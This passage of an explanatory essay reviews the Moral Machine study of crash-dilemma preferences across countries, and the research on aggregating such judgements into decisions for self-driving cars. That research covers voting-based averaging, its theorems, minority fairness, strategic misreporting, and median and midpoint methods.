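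The tree has three main branches. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster contains many Far Eastern countries, such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains the Latin American countries of Central and South America, France, and some territories it once governed.

The cluster names are only approximate. When the researchers divided the tree into nine groups, Vietnam and Tunisia were in the same group as the United Kingdom and the United States, while Hungary and Slovakia were with France in a branch of the Southern cluster. The researchers then paired each group with one of the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard chart of cultural values. About 54% of the countries matched, far more than expected by chance.

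The clusters differ in several ways:

- The preference for sparing the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster. The same is true of the preference for people of higher status.
- The Southern cluster has a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and for fit people.
- The Western cluster has a stronger preference for letting the car stay on course.
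- All three share about the same weak preference for pedestrians and the same moderate preference for people who cross legally.

Most of these are differences of degree. In the researchers' plots, the national AMCEs for sparing the young mostly lie between about 0.4 and 0.6. In a country at the low end, people still chose the younger group about 70% of the time, compared with 80% at the high end. Standardising the scores makes these gaps look large because it compares each country with the others rather than with having no preference.

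### What the national differences track

Awad and colleagues found that the more a country differs culturally from the United States, the more its choices in the game differ from American choices. The correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the countries ranked in the same order on both measures.

People in individualistic cultures, which emphasise the distinctive value of each person, more strongly preferred saving the larger group (a correlation of 0.5). People in collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for older members of the community, had a weaker preference for saving the young. The researchers regard these differences as a possible obstacle to universal machine ethics, because preferences about number and age are arguably the two that matter most for policy.

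People in countries that are richer or have a stronger rule of law were less likely to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues calculated that people in a country one standard deviation higher on a rule-of-law index spared law-abiding pedestrians 3.4 percentage points more. They suggest that people who grow up with weak institutions see others break rules more often and get punished for it less.

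The preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women have better prospects of health and survival. The preference for sparing high-status characters was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. This second pattern may arise because people who live with inequality absorb it into their moral views. But the researchers also point out that high-status people may be over-represented among the site's visitors, especially in unequal countries, in which case the result would partly reflect wealthy visitors favouring people like themselves. Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found the causes of any of these patterns.

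### Who played the game

People chose to take part in the Moral Machine, so they were not a random sample. About 70% of those who gave their details were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers reweighted the American respondents to match the age, gender, income and education of the country's population. Only the effect of being a pedestrian changed noticeably, while the other effects kept their direction and order. This supports the results for the United States, but the researchers did not repeat the analysis for the other 129 countries. Reweighting also assumes that people who play an online game about self-driving cars have the same moral views as people of the same age, gender, income and education who don't.

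Awad and colleagues also defend their sample by arguing that it probably resembles the tech-savvy people likely to buy self-driving cars first. That resemblance may be useful to a manufacturer, but it is a less convincing basis for public policy, because the cars will also endanger pedestrians who would never buy one.

The worldwide figures also depend on how much weight each country gets. Countries such as the United States, Russia and Germany supplied much of the data. Weighting countries equally would make Luxembourg count as much as China, and weighting them by population would let a few large ones dominate. The researchers describe each option as both justifiable and open to criticism, and they left the sample as it was. A "global preference" is therefore already an aggregate of preferences, with each country weighted by its number of visitors.

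### No way to choose equality

Visitors could not answer that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made the experiment insensitive to a preference for equality. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population, how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half of the participants had to say which of two groups the car should kill. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's global results, so in this respect the original finding replicated with a different sample and a simpler method.

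The rest had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who had the third option chose equality.

The new option didn't mention killing, which might have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered personal features such as age, gender and status.

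Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the game made people choose between black and white characters. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody should conclude from this that people want cars that discriminate by race.

In a reply published with the comment, Awad and colleagues agreed that how people are asked can affect their answers. But they objected to the first study's wording of the equality option, arguing that it could just as accurately have said the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. They noted that the less positive wording in the second study had lowered support for equality by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

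They also published data they had left out of the original article. After the dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The answers of 585,531 people showed the same preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding that had been strong in the dilemmas. The most common setting for gender, fitness, pedestrians and inaction was the midpoint. The slider answers clearly conflicted with the dilemmas only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment.

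| Feature | Choices in the dilemmas | Bigman and Gray's equality option | Most common slider setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strongly for more | Equality was not the most common answer | For more |
| Age | Strongly for the young | About 80% for equality | For the young |
| Obeying the law | For the law-abiding | Equality in the first study, 53% for the law-abiding in the second | For the law-abiding |
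| Status | For higher status | 85% for ignoring it in the second study | Equality |
| Fitness | Weakly for the fit | 89% for ignoring it in the second study | Equality |
| Gender | Weakly for women | 98% for equality in the first study | Equality |

The preference for saving more lives appears in all three methods, but the preferences based on gender, fitness and status do not, so it would be a mistake to use them as instructions for programming a car. The preference based on age is still in dispute. The sliders support the original result, but the software estimated each slider's starting position from the visitor's choices in the dilemmas. This could have pulled the answers towards those choices, even though more than 99% of people moved at least one slider.

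The disagreement may arise partly because the studies asked different questions. In the dilemmas, people decided a case, while Bigman and Gray asked people to endorse a rule. A person can favour the executive in a picture and still reject a policy of favouring executives. Awad and colleagues accept this for social status, and think users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the status bias in their choices.

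### What an average can hide

Awad and colleagues also answered the criticism about equality by pointing out that people who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided each case on something else, such as whether the car would swerve. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero.

That is true if nearly everyone ignored age, but a large minority could have done so without the result showing it. Imagine three towns that each have an AMCE of 0.50 for sparing the young:

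- In the first, half of the people always spare the young, and the other half ignore age.
- In the second, everyone spares the young in three cases out of four, depending on the circumstances.
- In the third, three quarters of the people always spare the young, and one quarter always spare the old.

A rule that favoured children would face very different opposition in these towns. In the first, half of the people think age should not count. In the third, a quarter think the car would kill the wrong person every time. An AMCE near zero is just as ambiguous, because the 53% for staying on course could mean that most people are indifferent or that two groups of similar size hold strong, opposing views.

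The demographic analysis does not show which town the world resembles. Men and women, or rich and poor, lean the same way on average, but each group could contain the same internal split. Each session also had only two dilemmas devoted to age, so most visitors gave little evidence of whether they were following a rule.

Awad and colleagues take the relative agreement within broad regions as a sign that "consensual machine ethics is not doomed from the start". But similar national averages are not a consensus in Zanetti's sense, because people within each country may still disagree a great deal. Visitors also never discussed cases with one another or said whether they could accept an outcome they had voted against, so the data cannot show where a compromise might lie.

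### Certain deaths and real risks

The game assumes that the car can identify with certainty who is a doctor, who is homeless, and who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed these assumptions to keep the project manageable. They also did not vary whether the characters were related to the respondent, because their earlier work had found that this had no strong effect.

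They also acknowledge that harm is more often possible than inevitable, and that cars will then have to divide the risk among people on the road. Suppose a car has to pass between a child on the pavement and an old man on a bicycle. Moving half a metre towards the man would lower the child's risk of death from three in a million to one in a million, and raise his from one in a million to five. We can't tell from the AMCE of 0.49 whether the car should move. The age dilemmas always had equal numbers on both sides and certain death for one side, so they show which group people preferred to spare when the harms were equal, but not how much extra risk to an old man they would accept to make a child safer.

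Awad and colleagues argue that society needs to agree on how to resolve dilemmas like those in the game, however rare they are. They are right that even rare dilemmas need a rule. But a rule for choosing who dies when someone is certain to die would not cover the small decisions about speed and distance that a car makes on every journey. A car may also be unable to tell an executive from anyone else, and Bigman and Gray note that ignoring personal features better fits these vehicles' current abilities.

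In the accepted manuscript of the article, Awad and colleagues warned that people's preferences might also shift once cars had killed identifiable people, and presented their data as a baseline for measuring that change. The published version omits this passage.

### What policymakers should do with the results

Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion and should not treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. Their example is the preference for sparing children, which conflicts with German rules that prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. They argue that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child, but they do not conclude that Germany should change its rules.

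## How can a machine turn many people's moral judgements into one decision?

Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine website to study how people judge accidents. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million decisions from the site to build a program that chooses between outcomes. They see the main obstacle as the lack of a formal statement of the true ethical principles, which philosophers have debated for centuries. They instead model each person's preferences and decide by a vote among the models.

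A car is meant to use the vote only if it has no technical way to avoid the accident and the law does not determine what to do.

### From pairwise choices to a decision

The system has four steps:

1. **Collect.** Voters compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list of numbers, called features, such as how many girls or doctors are in the group.
2. **Learn.** From each voter's answers, the program estimates a preference vector, β, which is a list of weights saying how much each feature counts for that voter.
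3. **Summarise.** The program averages all the vectors into one.
4. **Decide.** When a dilemma arises, the program scores each option with the average vector and picks the highest score.

To score an option *x*, the program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as β·*x*. People don't always answer consistently, so the model of a voter also adds random noise to each score, drawn from a bell curve. The voter then picks the option with the higher total. This gives the probability of choosing *x* over another option *z*:

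P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β·(*x* − *z*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives about 84%, and 2 gives about 98%. In the learning step, the program searches for the β that makes the voter's answers most probable.

With *N* voters, the summary vector is the plain mean:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) ÷ *N*

A car has a split second to decide, which is too short to run a million models, so the program needs a summary of them. Ideally, the summary would reproduce the average of all the voters' predicted rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to calculate this, so they matched the voters' average scores instead and proved that the mean vector does so best.

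### Why the voting rule stops mattering

In the five-voter election described earlier, plurality elected *a* and the Borda count elected *b*, so anyone who builds a voting system normally has to choose between such rules. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this choice makes no difference once the summary vector has replaced the voters.

The method treats the summary vector as an imaginary electorate. Each imaginary voter ranks the options by their scores after fresh random noise is added. Option *a* *swap-dominates* option *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. For example, *a*, *c*, *b* must be at least as common as *b*, *c*, *a*. In this electorate, the option with the higher score always swap-dominates the other, because the noise has the same spread for every option.

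The theorem applies to any voting rule with three properties. The rule must be anonymous, meaning that it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. It must be neutral, meaning that it treats all options alike. And it must be monotonic, meaning that moving an option up on some ballots never hurts that option. Under every such rule, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first.

The proof is simplest with two options. Suppose 60 voters prefer *a* and 40 prefer *b*, but some rule elects *b* alone. Now 20 of the 60 change their minds and put *b* first. Under a monotonic rule, *b* still wins and *a* still loses. The ballots are now the original ones with *a* and *b* exchanged, so a neutral rule must elect *a*, which is a contradiction. With more options, the same argument works under swap dominance, because in each pair of rankings that differ only by swapping *a* and *b*, any surplus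 ballots favour *a*.

Plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules have all three properties, so the program can pick the option with the highest score without holding a vote. This also avoids a problem with the Borda count, where removing losing options can change the winner. Suppose one voter ranks five options *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and another ranks them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. Option *x* beats *y* by six points to five. If *u* and *v* become unavailable, *y* beats *x* by three points to two, although neither voter has changed their mind. With the summary vector, an option's score doesn't depend on what else is available, so a car would not change its choice because a worse option had disappeared.

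*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extended the theorem to more voting rules, more kinds of noise, and two weaker ideas of what makes one option better than another. Under the first, an option is better if a majority prefers it to the other. Under the second, it is better if at least as many voters put it first as put the other first, at least as many put it in their top two, and so on down the ranking. The two ideas can conflict on ordinary ballots. Suppose four voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, three rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and two rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Six of the eleven prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* is better under the first idea, but *b* is better under the second because it has more first places (five against four) and appears more often in the top two (nine times against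 eight).

The conflict disappears if all the ballots come from a single model with suitable noise. Fioravanti and colleagues think this will help designers justify a machine's decisions by appealing to the good properties of many rules at once. But the rules agree because the model assumes an electorate without factions, so their agreement is not further evidence that the real voters would accept the decision.

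### When the summary overrules the voters

A small example shows how much the summary can differ from the judgements it summarises. Suppose only two features matter: the number of people spared and the number of lawful crossers spared. Option A spares three people, none of whom was crossing lawfully, so its features are (3, 0). Option B spares two people, both crossing lawfully, so its features are (2, 2).

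| | Weights (β) | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | (2, 0.2) | 6 | 4.4 | 94.5% |
| Voter 2 | (2, 0.2) | 6 | 4.4 | 94.5% |
| Voter 3 | (0.2, 3) | 0.6 | 6.4 | Almost 0% |
| Summary vector | (1.4, 1.13) | 4.2 | 5.07 | 19% |

Averaging the three voters' probabilities gives A about 63% of the vote, so any rule covered by the theorem would elect A. But the summary vector gives B the higher score, so the program picks B. The same rules would elect B if they were applied to the summary vector's imaginary electorate, where A has only 19%. The theorem guarantees that the rules all elect the same winner under the summary model, but that winner can differ from the one they would elect using the original voters.

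B wins because voter 3 scores it 5.8 points higher than A, while the other two voters together favour A by only 3.2 points. Letting one strong preference outweigh two weaker ones might be defensible, and a utilitarian would often do it. But the model infers the size of each voter's weights from how predictably that voter chooses, not from a direct measure of how strongly they feel.

Noothigattu and colleagues criticise a parallel project on kidney exchange for a similar inference. They point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, that doesn't mean society values the young patient nine times as much. Much the same objection applies to their own averaging step. Voters 1 and 2 choose A 94.5% of the time, and such a voter would give 14 consistent answers in a row about 45% of the time. With so few answers, the program could easily mistake them for people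 who would never choose B.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, which they did not build, of summarising the voters with a few vectors instead of one. In the example, two vectors weighted two thirds and one third would reproduce the electorate exactly, and A would win. But the theorem would no longer apply, so the designers would have to choose a voting rule after all.

### What the evaluation tested

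The dataset contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 per voter. Each outcome had 23 features: the number of each of the 20 types of character, the total number of characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary vector's choice with the Borda winner among the individual voter models on 3,000 dilemmas. Calculating all 1.3 million models' rankings would have taken too long, so they estimated the Borda winner by repeatedly picking a voter at random and drawing a ranking from that voter's model. The two methods agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Conflicts like the one between A and B are possible but were rare in these tests.

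This is good evidence that the summary step loses little. The comparison doesn't test whether the voter models are accurate, because both sides used the same models and nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen.

The researchers tested the learning step on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and five options per dilemma, the learned models produced the correct winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features instead of ten, these figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. With ten features and 40 voters, they were 89.3% and 94.9%. The Moral Machine has even more features and only about 14 comparisons per voter, which makes learning harder, but it has far more voters, and the errors in their models may partly cancel out.

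None of these tests shows whether the decisions are right. A program that reproduced its voters' choices perfectly would also reproduce their preference for executives over homeless people. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that using gender and profession as features is contentious, and that the features leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They also concede that visitors may have been poorly informed or answered too quickly, though they expect averaging to remove much of this noise.

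### Getting more from fourteen answers

When each voter has answered only a few questions, a program can use other voters' answers to help model that voter's judgements. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) assume that each person's weights come from a bell curve centred on the average for their group, such as a country. The program estimates the individual weights and the group's average at the same time. It also learns which weights tend to go together. For example, if people who care a lot about babies usually care about pregnant women too, an answer about one is evidence about the other.

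Their model also breaks characters down into shared traits, so an answer about a female doctor helps the program estimate the weights for women and for doctors in general.

Kim and colleagues trained the model on each person's first eight answers and tested it on the next five, using groups of 4 to 128 people. Its predictions improved as the group grew, but those of a model that treated each person separately did not. American visitors took longer to answer dilemmas for which the model's prediction was close to 50%, which suggests that the model partly captures which cases people find hard.

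If someone has answered only a few questions, the program's estimate of their views stays close to the group's average, so a person with unusual views looks more typical than they are.

Researchers can also use only voters who have answered many questions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps Moral Machine users with between 100 and 500 responses. This should make the individual models more reliable, but reaching 100 responses takes about eight sessions, and people who play that much may not resemble other visitors. In a later system for allocating food donations, many voters answered as many as 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

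### What a weighted sum misses

More data can't fix a model that has the wrong form. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) looked for patterns that a simple weighted sum misses. They fitted a weighted sum to 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians, using one set of weights for everybody. They also trained a neural network, a flexible program that can learn complicated patterns but is hard to interpret. Where the two models' predictions differed most, they looked for a missing moral principle and added it to the weighted sum.

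| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 75.6% |
| Plus the principles found with the network's help | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's choice in that dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row shows that about a fifth of choices went against the majority in the same dilemma, so no single model of the public could predict them.

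The added principles improved overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, but they corrected large errors in particular kinds of case. In some dilemmas, a car could stay on course and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The weighted sum added the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and together these outweighed the extra value it gave the person. In one such dilemma, it predicted that about 70% of people would choose to kill the person, but only about 30% chose to. A system can therefore score well on average and still make a choice that most of its voters would find appalling.

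Another failure involved children. Adding the same woman to both groups adds the same amount to each total, so it can't change which total is higher. Yet people judged a group crossing illegally more harshly when it contained a girl and a woman than when it contained only a girl, even though the other group had gained a woman too. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people hold adults responsible for breaking the law but excuse children. In a new experiment to check this, three of the four differences they had predicted were statistically significant.

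Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that questions about separate cases can't capture some people's priorities, because those priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a voter wants cars to spare men and women equally often over many accidents. This gives her no reason to pick either side in a single dilemma, so she answers at random and the program learns a weight of about zero for gender. If the other voters slightly favour women, the average vector will too. Because the program always picks the option with the highest score, it will then spare the woman every time the two sides are otherwise equal. This violates the voter's principle as completely as possible, and the designers could not have foreseen it from her answers.

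A person can also have two strong priorities and no way to rank them. Flanigan and Si give the example of choosing between saving 1,000 people and saving one's own mother. Someone forced to answer may pick arbitrarily, and the program will treat the answer as a real preference. In their simulations, letting people answer "undecided" considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. They have not shown that this works as well with real voters, who might say "undecided" just to avoid an unpleasant question.

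Interviews point to similar difficulties outside the trolley problem. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people would allocate kidneys, found that participants reached moral decisions in very different ways. It warns that combined preferences cannot represent a population if the models of individuals are inaccurate. It also found that discussion revealed aspects of people's reasoning that surveys often miss, and proposes combining such discussions with citizens' assemblies.

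### Other ways to average

Even perfect models of individual voters can be combined in more than one way. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain mean with the *angular mean*. The angular method scales every voter's vector to the same length, so that only its direction counts. The direction shows how a voter trades one feature off against another. The angular mean is the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors.

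In the example with options A and B, voters 1 and 2 have vectors about 6° from the axis for the number of people, and voter 3's vector is about 86° from it. The angular mean is about 33°, and the plain mean of the rescaled vectors is about 30°. Option A wins only below about 27°, so B still wins under both methods. Rescaling keeps the size of voter 3's weights from affecting the result, but the result still differs from the majority's choice.

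The choice of average hardly matters on the Moral Machine data. Baharav and colleagues treated 137 countries as the voters and found that the plain and angular means differed by only 0.03°, because the countries' vectors were similar, about 21° apart on average. When the researchers kept only the two features that produced the most disagreement, the gap between the two means grew to almost 10°. In such cases, the choice of average affects how much influence small groups have over the result.

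*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also uses 137 countries as voters, and fits one vector to each country's pooled answers. Like a national AMCE, this pooling hides disagreement within a country before the aggregation starts, so the similarity between countries does not show that the people in them are similar.

### Can a vote approximate moral truth?

There are two reasons to aggregate moral judgements, and they set different standards of success. One is to reach a decision that reflects what people want, in which case the system succeeds to the extent that it matches its voters. The other is to reach a morally better decision. Fioravanti and colleagues want procedures whose results come as close as possible to an "approximate" ground-truth ethical principle. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his co-authors that a combined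 system may be morally better than any individual, because people's idiosyncratic mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate".

The classic support for the idea that a group can judge better than its members is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of 101 voters finds it 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Adding more voters moves these two results closer to 100% and 0%.

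Averaging votes can cancel out careless clicks, but not a bias that most voters share. A system trained on visitors' answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas would learn their preference for high-status characters, however many people took part. The system's designers would need a standard other than the votes to call that preference a mistake.

Noothigattu and colleagues consider adding ethical and legal principles the most important next step. They propose to do this gradually, using the vote to decide whatever the principles don't settle. For example, the German rules against distinctions based on personal features would require a car's program to ignore age, gender and status when scoring options. The voters' judgements would determine only how much weight to give the remaining features, such as the number of lives at stake.

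## Does averaging moral views treat minorities fairly?

Noothigattu and colleagues checked that their averaged vector usually agrees with a vote of the whole population, but they didn't check which voters lose when the vector is used to settle a dispute. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyzes this for a population of two groups. Under averaging, the smaller group wins less than its share of the disputes even if everyone is honest, and it may win none if people misreport their views.

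### How often the minority wins

In the model, a minority makes up a share α < 1/2 of the population. Members of each group have the same preference vector, and every vector has length 1, so each person has equal weight in the average.

Suppose 30% of a town's residents belong to the minority, and the only features that matter are how many pedestrians and how many law-abiding people an option spares. The majority cares only about pedestrians, so its vector is (1, 0). The minority cares only about the law-abiding, so its vector is (0, 1), at 90° to the majority's. The aggregate is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3). If option X spares one more pedestrian than option Y, and Y spares two more law-abiding people than X, then X wins by 0.7 to 0.6. If Y spared three more law-abiding people instead, it would win by 0.9 to 0.7.

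To calculate how often each group wins, Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. A voter prefers Y to X if the direction from X to Y is within 90° of the voter's vector. Two voters whose vectors are an angle φ apart therefore disagree when that direction falls in either of two wedges of the circle, each φ wide, which happens in φ ÷ 180° of all cases.

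Let ψ be the angle between the aggregate and the majority's vector. By the same reasoning, the aggregate goes against the majority in ψ ÷ 180° of all cases. The minority wins all of these, because the aggregate lies between the two groups' vectors. Dividing one fraction by the other gives

minority's share of disputes = ψ ÷ φ

The angle ψ comes from trigonometry:

tan ψ = α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)

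In the town, tan ψ is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, so ψ is about 23.2°. The minority therefore wins 23.2 ÷ 90, or about 26%, of the disputes. Its share shrinks as the groups' views move further apart.

| Angle between the groups (φ) | Cases in dispute | Angle from majority to aggregate (ψ) | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
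| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

When the groups' vectors are more than 90° apart, their weights start to cancel. At 150°, the minority's vector is about (−0.87, 0.5), meaning the minority would rather spare passengers than pedestrians. Averaging cuts the weight on pedestrians from 1 to 0.44 but doesn't reverse it. Most of the minority's influence shortens the aggregate vector, which doesn't affect decisions because they depend only on the vector's direction.

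These shares are below 30%, but a majority vote on each dilemma would give the minority nothing. Averaging therefore gives the minority less than proportional influence would, but usually more than majority rule. Feffer and colleagues use proportionality as their benchmark, and someone who rejects it could defend averaging on other grounds. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' vectors and shows that, if each stakeholder's score measures their welfare, the option with the highest score under the average also has the highest average welfare. This justification is utilitarian, so it holds even if the same people keep losing. The weights in that system are never negative, so two stakeholders' vectors can't be more than 90° apart and the worst rows of the table can't arise.

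Minorities may also lose little from averaging in the Moral Machine data. The national vectors are 21° apart on average, and at that angle a 30% minority would win 29.8% of disputes. However, individuals may be much further apart than countries.

### When groups misreport their views

Feffer and colleagues next treat reporting as a game. Each group may report any vector of length 1 and wants the aggregate to be as close as possible to its true vector. A pure-strategy equilibrium is a pair of reports, chosen without randomising, where neither group could do better by changing only its own report.

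The majority can always cancel out the minority's report, because it has more weight. Suppose the minority in the town honestly reports (0, 1). The majority can report about (0.90, −0.43), pretending that it would rather spare people who break the law. The aggregate is then 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1), or about (0.63, 0), which points in exactly the same direction as the majority's true vector. The minority's share of disputes falls from 26% to zero, and the minority could not get a better result with any other report.

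These two reports form an equilibrium. The minority can turn the aggregate away from the majority's reported vector by at most arcsin(α ÷ (1 − α)), which is about 25.4° when α is 0.3. The majority has exaggerated by exactly this angle. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in every pure-strategy equilibrium.

However, an equilibrium exists only if the groups' true vectors are less than 180° − arcsin(α ÷ (1 − α)) apart, or about 154.6° here. Suppose they are 170° apart. If the majority exaggerates by 25.4° on one side, the minority does better by pulling the aggregate the other way. That gives the majority a reason to change its report, so the reports never settle.

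Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to conspire, as long as each knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the aggregate. That is plausible for a hospital committee but less so for the Moral Machine, where visitors saw pictures instead of vectors and each person had almost no effect on the average.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Members of real groups differ in their views. Feffer and colleagues say that the problems don't simply disappear in that case, but they don't prove it. The vectors of people who disagree partly cancel, so a divided group has a shorter average vector and less influence on the result. A divided minority would do worse than in the table, while a united minority facing a divided majority would do better.

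Real dilemmas also don't point in every direction equally often. If every dispute in the town set one extra pedestrian against three extra law-abiding people, the minority would win them all. The result about misreporting doesn't depend on which dilemmas arise, because the majority wins every dispute once the aggregate points the same way as the majority's true vector.

That result depends on people reporting vectors of a fixed length. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, people who choose more consistently get longer vectors. A small group that always answered the same way could outweigh a larger, less consistent one, so the majority could not be sure of cancelling it out.

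### Giving the minority its share

*Random dictatorship* picks one person at random and follows the vector that person reports. A 30% minority therefore wins 30% of disputes on average, however far apart the groups are. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then the machine follows it.

Feffer and colleagues accept that the method solves the problems of averaging, but report economists' objections that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. The outcome also depends on how often the draw takes place. With one draw for a whole fleet of cars, one resident's views would decide every accident. With a new draw for each accident, each group's views would decide some of them, but two identical accidents could end differently.

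The angular mean, which Baharav and colleagues compared with the plain mean, achieves proportionality in this model without using chance. For two uniform groups, it lies at an angle of αφ from the majority's vector, so the minority's share of disputes is αφ ÷ φ = α. In the town, switching from the plain mean to the angular mean moves the aggregate from 23.2° to 27° and raises the minority's share from 26% to 30%.

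A minority can still gain influence by exaggerating its views. If the minority in the town reported a vector 150° from the majority's instead of 90°, the angular mean would move to 45° and the minority would win half the disputes.

### From the median to the midpoint

A median is harder to manipulate because it depends on the order of the reports, not on how extreme they are. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value for each feature separately. In the two-group model, more than half the population reports the majority's value for every feature, so the median is the majority's vector. Feffer and colleagues point out that this gives nobody a reason to lie, but the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

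The median belongs to a family of methods called ℓp aggregation. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, use it to combine people's value systems, which record how much they prefer one value to another and how they judge particular actions in the light of each value. For a single number, the method chooses the result *s* that minimises

(*w*₁|*x*₁ − *s*|ᵖ + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *s*|ᵖ + … )^(1/*p*)

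where *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are people's answers and each *w* is the weight of that person's vote. A larger *p* makes large disagreements count for more.

Suppose five relatives of the old woman with the care robot rate how much weight the robot should give her privacy, from 0 to 1. Their answers are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and each counts equally.

| Setting | Result | Total distance from the five answers | Distance from the furthest answer |
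|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (median) | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| *p* = 2 (mean) | 0.36 | 1.56 | 0.54 |
| *p* = ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The median gives the two relatives who care most about privacy no influence. The midpoint doesn't depend on how many people hold each view, so it would still be 0.5 if a hundred more relatives answered 0.1. The mean takes every answer into account, but people can shift it by exaggerating. The relative who wants 0.6 could raise it from 0.36 to 0.44 by claiming to want 1. The same claim would raise the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.55 but leave the median at 0.1.

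Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate the method with survey data from 34 European countries, using a scale on which a score above 0.5 puts religiosity ahead of permissiveness. When they weight countries by population, the result is 0.444 at *p* = 1, which favors permissiveness, and 0.580 at *p* = ∞, which favors religiosity. The second result is the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. At *p* = ∞ the population weights drop out, and only these two countries affect the result.

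Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian because it minimises total disagreement, while the heart-transplant system uses the mean and is utilitarian because it maximises average welfare. The two groups of researchers measure people's losses differently, so the label "utilitarian" doesn't determine which method to use.

Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, recommend choosing *p* to fit the case. They think the median suits a population with similar views and the midpoint is better when a minority needs protection, such as when residents are deciding how to spend a city's budget and only a few would benefit from replacing stairs with ramps. They warn that the midpoint can over-represent a minority, and that researchers have barely studied the formal properties of ℓp aggregation for value systems.

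### Protecting the worst-off

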